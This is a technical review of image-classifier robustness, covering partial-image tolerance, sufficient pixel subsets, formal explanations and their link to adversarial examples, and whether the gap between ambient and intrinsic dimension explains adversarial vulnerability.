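The 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, which ranked patches by how much they reveal about the rest of the image, can also be used to compare how well transformers tolerate missing patches with how much information remains in the image. The following table shows two versions of ViT-B, a vision transformer, tested on images with random patches removed. Only one was also trained with patches missing.

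| Patches removed in testing | Trained on complete images | Trained on partial images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| 30% | 80.0% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 74.4% | 78.9% |
| 78% | 22.4% | 67.3% |

With up to half of the patches removed, tolerance nearly matches what the remaining information allows. With 78% removed, the gap is 45 points, so leaving patches out doesn't by itself make a transformer tolerant of large losses. In the earlier experiment, DeiT kept about 60% accuracy with 80% of the patches black. The difference may come from DeiT's heavy augmentation, since Guo and colleagues used only mirror reflections, but neither study tested this.

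Keeping the best-ranked patches instead of random ones improved the accuracy of the network trained on partial images at every level of removal, by less than half a point at 30% and 50% and by 3.3 points at 78%. The network trained on complete images was less accurate with ranked patches at 30% and 50% removal and improved only at 78%, where its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.0%. The best patches to keep therefore depend partly on how the network was trained.

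Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by how closely its final vector matched the class token, from which the network predicts the label. Removing up to 70% of the patches, highest scores first, did not hurt the accuracy of a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, and in some cases raised it slightly. Removing the lowest-scoring patches first cut accuracy by as much as 60% when 70% of the patches were gone.

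The high-scoring patches were mostly in the background. Shi and colleagues propose that attention spreads information about the object into the many background patches, and that the class token then collects it from them. The removal test shows that the network can classify images without those patches, but it doesn't show how information about the object got into them. A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. When the researchers restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the share of photographs whose top-scoring patch lay on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the spreading seems to be useful for classification.

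Satellite images often have no single foreground object, and classifiers can be trained on them with even more patches removed. In *Hide and Seek*, Papazafeiropoulos, Bountos and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers on BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images of Europe with 19 types of land use, using a random 15% of the patches, or about nine per image. When tested on complete images, these networks reached 99.4% of the score of networks trained on complete images. Because no patches were removed in the test, this result measures how much of each image is needed for training, not how well classifiers tolerate missing patches or how much information the remaining patches contain.

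They also removed patches at test time. On BigEarthNet, the networks kept almost their full score with only 25% of the patches, especially if they had trained on partial images. On MLRSNet, a more varied collection of aerial and satellite scenes with 60 classes, scores stayed high until half of the patches were gone. A type of land use usually covers many patches, so most random selections include some evidence of it.

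Tasks that require a label for every pixel were more sensitive to missing patches. In MARIDA, a collection of images for detecting floating debris, the targets are small relative to the surrounding sea, so losing even a few patches can hide a whole target. Networks trained on complete MARIDA images maintained their performance with 75% of the patches.

### Why an average does not describe the worst case

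A test with random masks gives an average over masks. An attacker who chooses the mask needs only one that works:

random-removal accuracy = average over images x and masks M of [1 if the label of x under M is right, else 0]

worst-case accuracy = average over images x of the minimum over M of [1 if the label of x under M is right, else 0]

Naseer and colleagues averaged their random-removal results over five runs, but there are about 6 × 10⁵⁷ ways to remove 98 of 196 patches. If a network misclassified every photograph under one in a thousand of these masks, it would score 99.9% in a random test and 0% against an attacker who could find those masks.

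Removing selected pixels can lower accuracy much more than removing random ones. Hooker and colleagues also removed the pixels ranked most important by VarGrad, which scores pixels by how much a network's gradients vary when noise is added to the image. With 90% of the pixels gone, retrained networks had an accuracy of 10.4%, compared with 63.5% after random removal. With 50% gone, the accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 69.1%. These results don't establish the worst case, because another choice of pixels might lower accuracy further.

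Failing to find a harmful mask is weak evidence that none exists, because the method for choosing which pixels to remove may be poor. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels with the highest plain gradient scores, retrained networks still reached 66.8% accuracy, higher than after random removal.

Removing pixels only takes evidence away, but an attacker who repaints them with an adversarial patch can add evidence for another class. A network could therefore classify an image correctly under every possible mask of a given size and still misclassify it when someone repaints a region no larger than that.

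## The smallest part of an image that keeps its classification

Removing carefully chosen pixels, rather than random ones, can erase far more of an image before the classifier's answer changes. A *sufficient subset* is a set of pixels that preserves the classifier's decision when all the other pixels are blank.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for small subsets of pixels that preserve an image's classification in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used the test photographs that each network classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, about 25 of the 1,024 pixels were enough to keep the confidence at that level.

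### How the search works

For an image x and a class c, a subset S is sufficient if

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the network's confidence in the class, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the average colour, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. S should also be minimal, although a practical search only approximates this.

For CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues used an older method that removes one pixel at a time. At each step, it tries blanking each remaining pixel and removes the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. Once the whole image is blank, it restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches τ. This takes about half a million runs of the network per image, and would take about 4 billion for an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

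They therefore developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS (for "sufficient input subsets"), which works like this:

1. Start with the complete image and a mask M that is 0 for every pixel. A value of 1 will mean "blanked".
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence f(x ⊙ (1 − M)) with respect to M. This estimates, for all pixels at once, how the confidence would change if each pixel were blank.
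3. Blank the 100 remaining pixels whose loss should do the least harm, and put them on top of a stack.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole image is blank, which takes about 900 rounds.
5. Take the groups off the stack, last one first, and restore them until the confidence reaches τ.

The last step checks the result with the network itself, so the subset is certain to be sufficient. It may be larger than necessary, because the gradient is only a local estimate and the method handles pixels in batches of a hundred.

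### Subsets that people can't recognise

Carter and colleagues asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants saw only the 5% of each photograph's pixels that the search had ranked highest, then the top 30%, then the top 50%, and their accuracy was 19%, 40% and 68% respectively. People score roughly 94% on complete CIFAR-10 images, and guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues suggest that the participants beat guessing at 5% because of colour, since a few blue pixels hint at a plane, a ship or a bird.

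Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier treats pixels that mean nothing to a person as strong evidence for a class. There were only four participants, and none had practised on speckled images, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem. When Carter and colleagues ran the search on an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, it too was confident about sparse subsets of pixels that look like noise.

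On ImageNet, Inception v3, another convolutional network, needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" (the tall fur hat) to 40% for "English foxhound". For a photograph of a pizza, the subset lay along the plate and the table around it. For a traffic light, it consisted of pixels in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the chosen pixels were concentrated along the borders of the image, where the object seldom is.

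Carter and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that border pixels are *sufficient* for Inception v3's classifications, but not their stronger conclusion that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. A network that can classify an image from its border may still use the object when it is visible. The location of a subset also depends partly on the search. On CIFAR-10, the batched search again favoured the edges, while the one-pixel search produced a different pattern. For one network, the one-pixel subsets were concentrated along the bottom border, but moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random.

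### Retraining on the subsets alone

Testing a network on pixels selected to keep that same network confident is partly circular. Carter and colleagues therefore reduced every training and test image to its highest-ranked pixels, 5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet, and trained new networks on these alone. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of random pixels.

| Network | Pixels kept | Original network, complete images | Original network, selected pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
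|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 5% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 5% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 10% | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 10% | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

The researchers call the patterns valid statistics of the benchmark because new networks trained on the subsets learned patterns that also predicted the labels of test images they had never seen. If the original networks' confidence had been an accident, as neural networks' confidence on strange inputs often is, the subsets would have contained nothing useful to learn. Unlike adversarial perturbations, the patterns consist of unaltered pixels. A classifier that uses them is doing what its training rewards, so its test accuracy won't reveal that it relies on them.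 It may fail on photographs from another source, where the same patterns no longer go with the same labels.

The choice of pixels can itself reveal the classification, because the search uses the complete image and the original network's output to choose them. For example, if a search always kept pixels from the top half of cat images and the bottom half of dog images, a new network could distinguish cats from dogs by the pixels' positions alone.

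The results suggest that ResNet18's predictions leaked into the pixel selection. ResNet20, the smallest of the CIFAR-10 networks, scores 92.5% on complete images. When Carter and colleagues trained and tested it on the pixels selected with the larger ResNet18, it scored 94.9%, almost as much as ResNet18 itself. It is hard to see how else a network could improve after losing 95% of every image. On ImageNet, Inception v3's top prediction was right more often with selected pixels than with random ones, but the correct class was among its top five predictions slightly less often (83.7% against 85.4%). That also fits a selection that favours one particular class.

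The retraining result therefore shows that the selected patterns correlate with the labels in new images, but it probably overstates how informative those few pixels are by themselves.

### One subset or several

An image can have more than one sufficient subset. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, describe a goldfinch photograph in which three different regions are each classified as "goldfinch" with very high confidence. They then counted such regions in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using VGGNet, an older convolutional network.

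To keep the search manageable, they divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. A combination of patches counted as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of VGGNet's confidence in the whole image and no smaller part of it did. The search started from the most promising single patches, added one patch at a time, and kept up to 15 of the best combinations at each step.

For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the area, were enough to keep the classification. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 subsets per image with no patch in common, but their breakdown implies an average near 1.2, since 79% of images have only one such subset and about 18% have two or more. If two subsets may share one patch, at least 31% of the images have several.

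These counts are probably too low. A search that kept 15 combinations found more subsets than one that kept three, and the coarse grid also misses some. An object that fits inside one of the 49 patches can't supply two separate subsets, even if its head and its tail would each be enough.

Shitole and colleagues present their results as structured attention graphs. Each sufficient subset of patches is at the top, and below it are the versions with one patch removed, each labeled with the classifier's confidence. A large drop in confidence means that the missing patch is necessary to that subset. Removing the same patch from the complete image may not change the classification, because the image can contain another sufficient subset without it.

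The smallest part of an image that keeps its classification is also specific to a particular trained network. One ResNet18 scored 94.8% on the 5% of pixels that Carter and colleagues had used it to select. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, scored 25.8% on those pixels.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Its search tool, ReX, blanks out large blocks in various combinations, subdivides the blocks that matter, and repeats this from different starting divisions to rank the pixels. It then adds pixels in that order until the network's original top class returns. The resulting subset ranged on average from 5% of the image for a very large ConvNeXt network to 25% for Inception-ResNet V2. For a photograph of a seashell, the subsets for one ResNet and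 another network did not overlap.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small image subsets sufficient for the largest networks may be a sign of overfitting. They also note that subset size seems to reflect how well a network classifies partly blanked-out images. This is a simpler explanation, given how much black areas disrupt some networks' classifications.

The size of the smallest part found depends about as much on the search method as on the network. ReX needed 24% of the image for Inception v3 to keep the right top class, while Carter and colleagues needed 9% to meet a stricter requirement of 90% confidence. Part of the gap may come from the images, since Carter and colleagues left out those that the network classified with low confidence. Neither method finds the true minimum. Kelly and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is intractable, so every published size is an upper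 limit on it.

Carter and colleagues found larger subsets for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, but Kelly and colleagues found the opposite for all 15 networks. Their different definitions may explain this. Carter and colleagues compared only images above a given confidence and required the subset to reach that confidence too. Kelly and colleagues included images on which the network was unsure, where removing some pixels can easily change the predicted class.

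### Subsets that fix the label

All of these searches fill the removed pixels with something neutral, but an attacker can fill them with anything. A *strict* sufficient subset preserves the label for every possible filling of the other pixels, so an attacker who changes only those other pixels cannot change the label.

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation of a class as a minimal set of input values that guarantees the class, whatever the other values are. It defines a counterexample as a minimal set of values that guarantees some other class. The paper proves that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one value. Otherwise, a single input could contain both, and the classifier would have to give it two labels.

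This theorem covers all possible inputs. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves a version for a single input, which applies to an attack on a given photograph. Let S be a strict sufficient subset of the photograph and T the set of pixels an attacker changes. If S and T share no pixels, the attacker has changed only pixels outside S, so the label stays the same. A successful attack must therefore change at least one pixel in every strict sufficient subset.

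Suppose an image has nine pixels, divided into three groups of three, and all nine are bright. A classifier labels the image "cat" if at least one group is entirely bright, and "dog" otherwise. Each group is a strict sufficient subset, because as long as its three pixels stay bright, the other six can't change the label. The groups don't overlap, so an attacker has to darken at least three pixels, one in each group, to change the label. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose those three pixels. Darkening all six pixels in two of the groups leaves the label unchanged, because the third group is still bright.

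If a classifier labels a nine-pixel image "cat" only when all nine pixels are bright, the only set of pixels sufficient to keep that label is the whole image, and darkening any one pixel changes the label. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the only sufficient set is {1, 2, 3} and changing any one of the three features can change the prediction. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) describes a small classifier with two separate sufficient sets, {1, 2} and {3}, so an attacker has to change feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2.

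An image with k strict subsets that don't overlap keeps its label under any change to k − 1 pixels. Conversely, if an attack succeeds by changing 30 pixels, the image has at most 30 such subsets. Having one small strict subset doesn't make a classifier robust. The earlier classifier that uses only the top-left square has a strict subset of one square, and repainting that square fools it.

Overlapping subsets can also protect an image. In the earlier example of 196 tinted squares and a majority vote, any 99 squares fix the label. Any two sets of 99 must overlap, because separate sets would need 198 squares, but an attacker must still repaint at least 98. The exact number is the size of the smallest set of pixels that includes a member of every strict subset, called a minimum hitting set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding this set is NP-hard,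 meaning that no known method is fast in every case, though modern solvers often succeed in practice.

### Why the blank-filled subsets give no guarantee

Carter and colleagues tested each subset of pixels with only one filling for the rest of the image, the average colour. If 51 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image are kept, the number of ways to fill in the other 973 has about 7,000 digits. Keeping the classification with one filling is almost no evidence that the subset would keep it with the others.

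The theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues also shows that many of the blank-filled subsets can't be strict. If 25 pixels keep one photograph classified as a cat, another 25 keep a second photograph classified as a truck, and the two subsets have no position in common, then one image can contain both. That image gets only one label, so at least one of the subsets doesn't fix its label. If the positions were random, a little over half of all pairs of subsets with different labels would have no position in common. Real subsets cluster, so the actual share may be lower, but with so few pixels, pairs without overlap should be easy to find.

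*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies a standard between testing one filling and testing every possible filling. The label must stay the same with at least a given probability when the values outside the kept part are random. This is more informative than testing a single blank filling, but it still measures an average rather than the worst case.

### Why small changes to every pixel get around the subsets

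The limit on which pixels the attacker can change is useful against an L0 budget, which caps the number of changed pixels. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, as with the tinted squares, and so changes every strict subset of the pixels at once.

In the nine-pixel example, suppose a pixel counts as bright if its value is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all nine pixels have the value 0.52. With the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, an attacker can lower them all to 0.49. All three groups then turn dark and the answer becomes "dog". If the pixels had the value 0.9, the same attack would lower them all without changing the answer. Each pixel's distance from the threshold protects the image here, and the number of subsets does not affect that distance.

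For small changes, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them ensures that no change to the others within a distance ε alters the prediction. The duality still holds, so every adversarial example within ε must change at least one feature in each sufficient set. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) notes the special case in which no adversarial example exists within ε. The empty set is then sufficient, because no pixel needs to be fixed to keep the label.

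The adapted subsets are easier to find, because they only have to preserve the classification under small changes to the other pixels. If an image has ten such subsets, no two of which share a pixel, an attacker who can change at most nine pixels, each by no more than ε, can't alter the label. But an ordinary L-infinity attacker can change any number of pixels, including some in all ten subsets.

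## Whether redundant dimensions create adversarial examples

An L-infinity attacker can change every pixel, so adding pixels gives the attacker more values to alter. If most pixels are redundant, the classifier learns little from them, and they may seem only to do harm. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018) took this idea furthest in *One Bit Matters*, which describes adversarial examples as an abuse of redundancy and claims to prove that a classifier can't have them without redundancy.

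### A theorem about redundant features

Wang and colleagues begin with a small network that takes three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. It has to classify whether x₁ and x₂ are equal, so x₃ is irrelevant. Suppose one unit detects when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 by firing when their sum reaches 2. If x₃ also feeds into that unit with a weight of 1, the input (1, 0, 1) also gives a sum of 2, so the unit fires and the network wrongly classifies x₁ and x₂ as equal.

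They gave x₃ two connections into the network and tried all nine combinations of the weights −1, 0 and 1. Only the network with both weights at 0 classified all eight possible inputs correctly. They report four or six errors for each of the others. The counts of six are puzzling, because x₃ adds nothing when it is 0, so the network should still classify those four inputs correctly. The example does show that an irrelevant input is harmless if the network gives it no weight.

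For the general case, they write a classifier as f(x) = g(T(x)), where T turns the image into features and g makes the decision. The features are *sufficient* if they keep all the information that the image contains about the label. They are *minimal* if no other sufficient features have lower entropy. The redundancy of T is its excess entropy, in bits:

R = H(T(X)) − H(T_min(X))

Wang and colleagues' measure of redundancy, R, differs from both predictive and label redundancy and is closer to a measure of irrelevance. Adding a pixel of random noise increases R if the features include it, but copying a pixel doesn't, because a copy doesn't raise the entropy. A photograph's predictable pixels therefore contribute little to R.

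Their theorem states that if T is sufficient and adversarial examples exist, T is not minimal. The proof constructs other features, T′, which match T on ordinary images but give each adversarial image the features of some ordinary image. T′ takes fewer values, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it has lower entropy and that T is not minimal.

The theorem fails if adversarial images never occur in the data. Entropy depends only on how often each feature value occurs, so changing the features of an image that has probability zero doesn't change the entropy. Suppose a network labels every real photograph correctly as "cat" or "dog", both equally common, and let its one-bit output be the feature. That bit is sufficient, and no sufficient feature could have lower entropy. But the network may still output "dog" for an altered image of a cat that no camera would produce.

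If adversarial images have nonzero probability, the proof needs T′ to remain sufficient, which Wang and colleagues assert but do not show. The proof lowers the entropy by giving every adversarial image the most common feature value. Altered cats and altered dogs then share the same value, which can destroy information about the label.

Even a repaired theorem would predict little. With 1,000 equally common classes, minimal sufficient features need contain only about 10 bits, but ResNet-50 classifies images using 2,048 numbers, with or without adversarial training. If nearly every network has redundant features, including the robust ones, we can't use redundancy to predict which networks are vulnerable.

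Wang and colleagues found that as they trained networks on a larger share of adversarial images, the networks became more accurate under attack and the entropy of their last-layer features fell. But adversarial training changes many things at once, so the lower entropy may be a side effect rather than the cause of the higher accuracy.

They also suggested detecting adversarial images by their complexity, since altered images compress less well. On CIFAR-10, a crude one-step attack raised the compressed size from 741.36 to 872.40 bytes. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, raised it only to 741.56 bytes, an increase of 0.2 bytes that is almost useless for detection.

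### Why copies of a pixel do no harm by themselves

In a simple example, every image has n pixels, all +0.5 for one class and all −0.5 for the other. These images are as redundant as possible, since any one pixel predicts the others and the label. If a classifier uses the sign of the average pixel, an attacker has to move the pixels by an average of 0.5 to bring that average to zero, whether there are 100 pixels or 10,000. Each added pixel gives the attacker another value to change, but it also adds evidence that the attacker has to overcome.

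Now add a second set of weights to the classifier, alternately positive and negative, like a checkerboard, with a Euclidean norm of 0.5. For an even number of pixels, the score becomes

s = sum over i of (1/n + vᵢ)xᵢ, where vᵢ = ±0.5/√n

All the pixels in a clean image are equal, so the alternating weights cancel and both classifiers give identical scores. But if an attacker moves each pixel by ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, the score of the classifier with alternating weights changes by 0.5ε√n (for n above 4). The clean score is 0.5 in size, so a change of 1/√n per pixel brings it to zero.

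| Pixels | L-infinity change needed, averaging only | L-infinity change needed, alternating weights added | L2 change needed, averaging only | L2 change needed, alternating weights added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 1.00 |

With the alternating weights, an attacker who can change all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image needs to change each by only about 8/255, the usual perturbation limit. As the number of pixels grows, the total L2 change levels off near 1, but the attacker can spread it over more pixels, so the change to each one keeps shrinking.

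The copies do harm only when the classifier has weights in directions absent from the data. Ordinary training can leave such weights in place because they start at random values and gradient descent changes them only if the training images contain a matching pattern. No image here contains a checkerboard, so the checkerboard weights keep their initial values. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, would gradually remove them.

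### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

An image's ambient dimension D is its number of input values. Its intrinsic dimension d is the much smaller number of directions in which real images vary locally. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) similarly argue that the gap between these dimensions, g = D − d, is the root cause of neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial changes that people don't notice.

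Three methods gave estimates of the intrinsic dimension of several image collections. Local PCA counts the main directions of variation among similar images. The maximum-likelihood method uses the distances from each image to its five nearest neighbours, and TwoNN compares the distances to the nearest two.

| Images | Ambient dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
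| MNIST digits | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 by 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| The same, 128 by 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| The same, 320 by 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The methods give conflicting results on whether digits or CIFAR-10 photographs have the higher intrinsic dimension. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also warn that TwoNN underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it. Still, a large gap would remain even if the true values were several times higher.

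In the model that Haldar and colleagues analyse, images fall into k clusters, and each cluster has one of two labels. A signal x of d numbers becomes an image of D numbers:

x̃ = Mx + ζ + ω

The matrix M places the signal in the larger space without changing any distances. The offset ζ is random, with variance τ² in each coordinate, but all images in a cluster share it. The last term, ω, is a small amount of noise. A two-layer network then trains on these images until it converges.

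An *on-manifold* attack changes an image only in the d directions that carry the signal, so it should alter what a person sees as well. An *off-manifold* attack uses only the other g directions. Haldar and colleagues prove that the network will, with high probability, classify new images from the same clusters correctly. They also prove that an off-manifold change can, with high probability, reverse the label, and that its size need be at most of the order of

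L2: d / (c√(kgτ²))

L-infinity: d√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ)

Here c is the share of clusters with the less common label. The assumptions require τ² to shrink at least as fast as 1/D as the images get larger. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the L2 bound levels off, while the L-infinity bound falls towards zero roughly as 1/√g. The alternating weights produced the same pattern.

Off-manifold attacks aren't especially small in total L2 size, and Haldar and colleagues note that the bound for on-manifold attacks is comparable or somewhat smaller. Under L-infinity, the theorem gives off-manifold attacks a clear advantage, but in their simulations the largest change that the on-manifold attack made to any value also shrank towards zero. They attribute this to the random M they used, which spread the signal over all the coordinates. The off-manifold advantage therefore depends partly on how the signal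 is distributed across the pixels.

The simulations otherwise matched the theory. When Haldar and colleagues kept the intrinsic dimension at 100 and increased the ambient dimension, the L2 attack strength needed to cut accuracy to 10% fell and then levelled off. When the attack could use any direction, the share of it that was on-manifold shrank as the ambient dimension grew. When they instead fixed the ambient dimension at 2,000 and raised the intrinsic dimension, the networks became more robust.

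These networks can be vulnerable even without leftover initial weights. When such a network converges, its first-layer weights are weighted sums of the training images, so they include the offsets ζ. Haldar and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 analysis by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, in which the images lie exactly in a linear subspace and have no offsets. In that setting, the weights outside the subspace would become negligible at convergence, so the vulnerability depends on large initial weights and on stopping training after a finite time, as in the checkerboard example.

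To check this, Haldar and colleagues reduced the initial weights in their simulation to a hundredth of their usual size and, separately, added weight decay. Either change made the networks slightly more robust, but they remained about as vulnerable to off-manifold attacks. This supports the idea that the offsets are a source of the problem, at least in data built to contain them.

### Padding digits and enlarging photographs

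Haldar and colleagues added dimensions without adding information by putting a border of mid-grey pixels around MNIST digits. A border P pixels wide gives an image of (28 + 2P)² pixels, so a three-pixel border raises the number from 784 to 1,156. (The increase given in the paper, 4P² + 2P, is a misprint.) The L2 change needed to fool a convolutional network shrank as the border widened, then levelled off. The networks also became less robust to L-infinity attacks, both on the digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

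The border is the same in every image, so it can't help distinguish the digits. But a constant grey pixel can act as an extra bias term, a fixed number that the network adds to a unit's input. Training can therefore give the pixel a nonzero weight, which lets an attacker alter the unit's input by changing the pixel.

The padding also enlarged the network. Its first fully connected layer has 1,568 inputs with no border and 3,200 with a six-pixel border, so some of the effect may come from the additional weights. An attack restricted to the original 784 pixels would show how much of the vulnerability comes from changes to the border pixels.

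Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. The networks were about 99% accurate on clean images, and the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed across resolutions. Under an L-infinity attack of a given strength, robust accuracy was lower at higher resolutions.

However, an equal L-infinity budget allows a larger total change in a larger image. At 8/255, the change can reach an L2 size of 3.5 in an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and 17.4 at 320 by 320. If fooling a network took the same total L2 change at both resolutions, it would therefore take only about a fifth of the L-infinity budget at 320 by 320. Higher resolution also adds real detail, such as the texture of fur, and a filter of fixed size covers a smaller part of the dog. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from the dimension gap.

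A useful comparison for such results is a classifier that first averages blocks of pixels to shrink every image to 64 by 64. Larger images don't make this classifier easier to fool, because the change needed per pixel stays the same and the total L2 change grows in proportion to the image's width. A classifier can become easier to fool per pixel as images get larger only if it responds to finer patterns than this one does.

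Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared resolutions more systematically. They shrank photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks of four designs, each with ordinary training, adversarial training, or one of two ways of cleaning up the input.

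They found the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change generally fell as the resolution increased. The table gives the result for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust of the seed classifiers at these three resolutions. The other columns are calculated from the mean squared change.

| Image width | Mean squared change | Typical change per value (0-to-255 scale) | Total L2 change | Total L2 change if the change per value had stayed constant |
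|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.000100 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 0.0000736 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 400 | 0.0000432 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

At higher resolutions, fooling the network took a smaller change per value but a larger change in total. Whether resolution "increases vulnerability" depends on which measure matters. The change per value is probably the better guide to how visible an attack is, and by that measure the attacker at 400 pixels needed about a third less change than against a classifier that shrinks its input.

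One of the four designs uses CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network had the same number of inputs at every resolution. But the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended version on the seed images still fell tenfold between 64 and 400 pixels. More network inputs can't explain this drop, though the finer detail in the larger originals might.

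Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that forcing a particular wrong label required only a modestly larger change than causing any error, and that the difference narrowed as resolution increased. They left open whether the general trend comes from high-dimensional geometry or from how the networks are built.

### Bounds that apply to every classifier

Some theorists argue that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine one such result, by Shafahi and colleagues, for images whose n values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to a class, and the probability density of the real images in that class never exceeds U. Then a random image of the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

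1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the images of a class were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1. The probability would then be at least 99.3% for ε = 1, regardless of the number of pixels. An L2 distance of 1 is small, since two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 23 apart.

Neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, so the images of a class occupy a tiny part of the space at enormous density. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of each class by fitting a box around its images, after adding tens of thousands of altered copies so that the calculation would work. For the seed photographs at 96 by 96 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of about e^(−80,000). U is then at least e^80,000, so the bound guarantees nothing.

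The box is a crude estimate, and the altered copies aren't a true sample of the class. But the bound fails by such a wide margin that a better estimate is unlikely to make it hold.

A theorem by Pal and colleagues supports the opposite view. It shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Predictive redundancy produces this kind of concentration, so it helps make robustness possible. However, the classes must also be far enough apart.

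Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive because the setting is simple. Duplicating pixels doesn't necessarily make the digits harder to classify robustly, since a classifier can average each block and recover the original digit.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about real images by considering every possible image of n by n pixels. They treat two images as one step apart if they differ in a single colour value. Any set containing at most half of all images then grows rapidly when it is expanded to include every image within a number of steps proportional to n. If a class contains at most half of all images, nearly all of its images must therefore be close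 to an image outside the class.

For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the formula implies that changing at most 633 of the 150,528 colour values is enough to reclassify more than 99% of the images in any class that contains no more than half of all images. At most one class can be larger than that, so the result covers all the others.

No bound that covers every classifier can be much tighter. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that adds up all the colour values and reports whether the sum is above or below half its maximum. At the same image size, at least half of the images in one of its classes keep their label under any change to 46 values, and this number of values also grows in proportion to n.

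But nearly all possible images look like static. Photographs make up such a small share of them that a classifier could be robust on every photograph ever taken without violating the bound. Dai and Gifford point out that the bound applies even to a person who labels images on a screen and leaves the static unlabelled. In random static, no pixel helps to predict another, so the vulnerability they prove doesn't come from predictive redundancy.

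### Different networks trained on the same images

The dimension gap is a property of the images, so it should be the same for all networks trained on the same photographs. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks trained to classify CIFAR-10. Their robust accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 0% to more than 70%, a difference that the gap in the original photographs can't explain.

Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes the gap, because the altered training images vary in all D directions. This may explain why adversarial training helps, but not why one adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 43% robust accuracy and another 71%.

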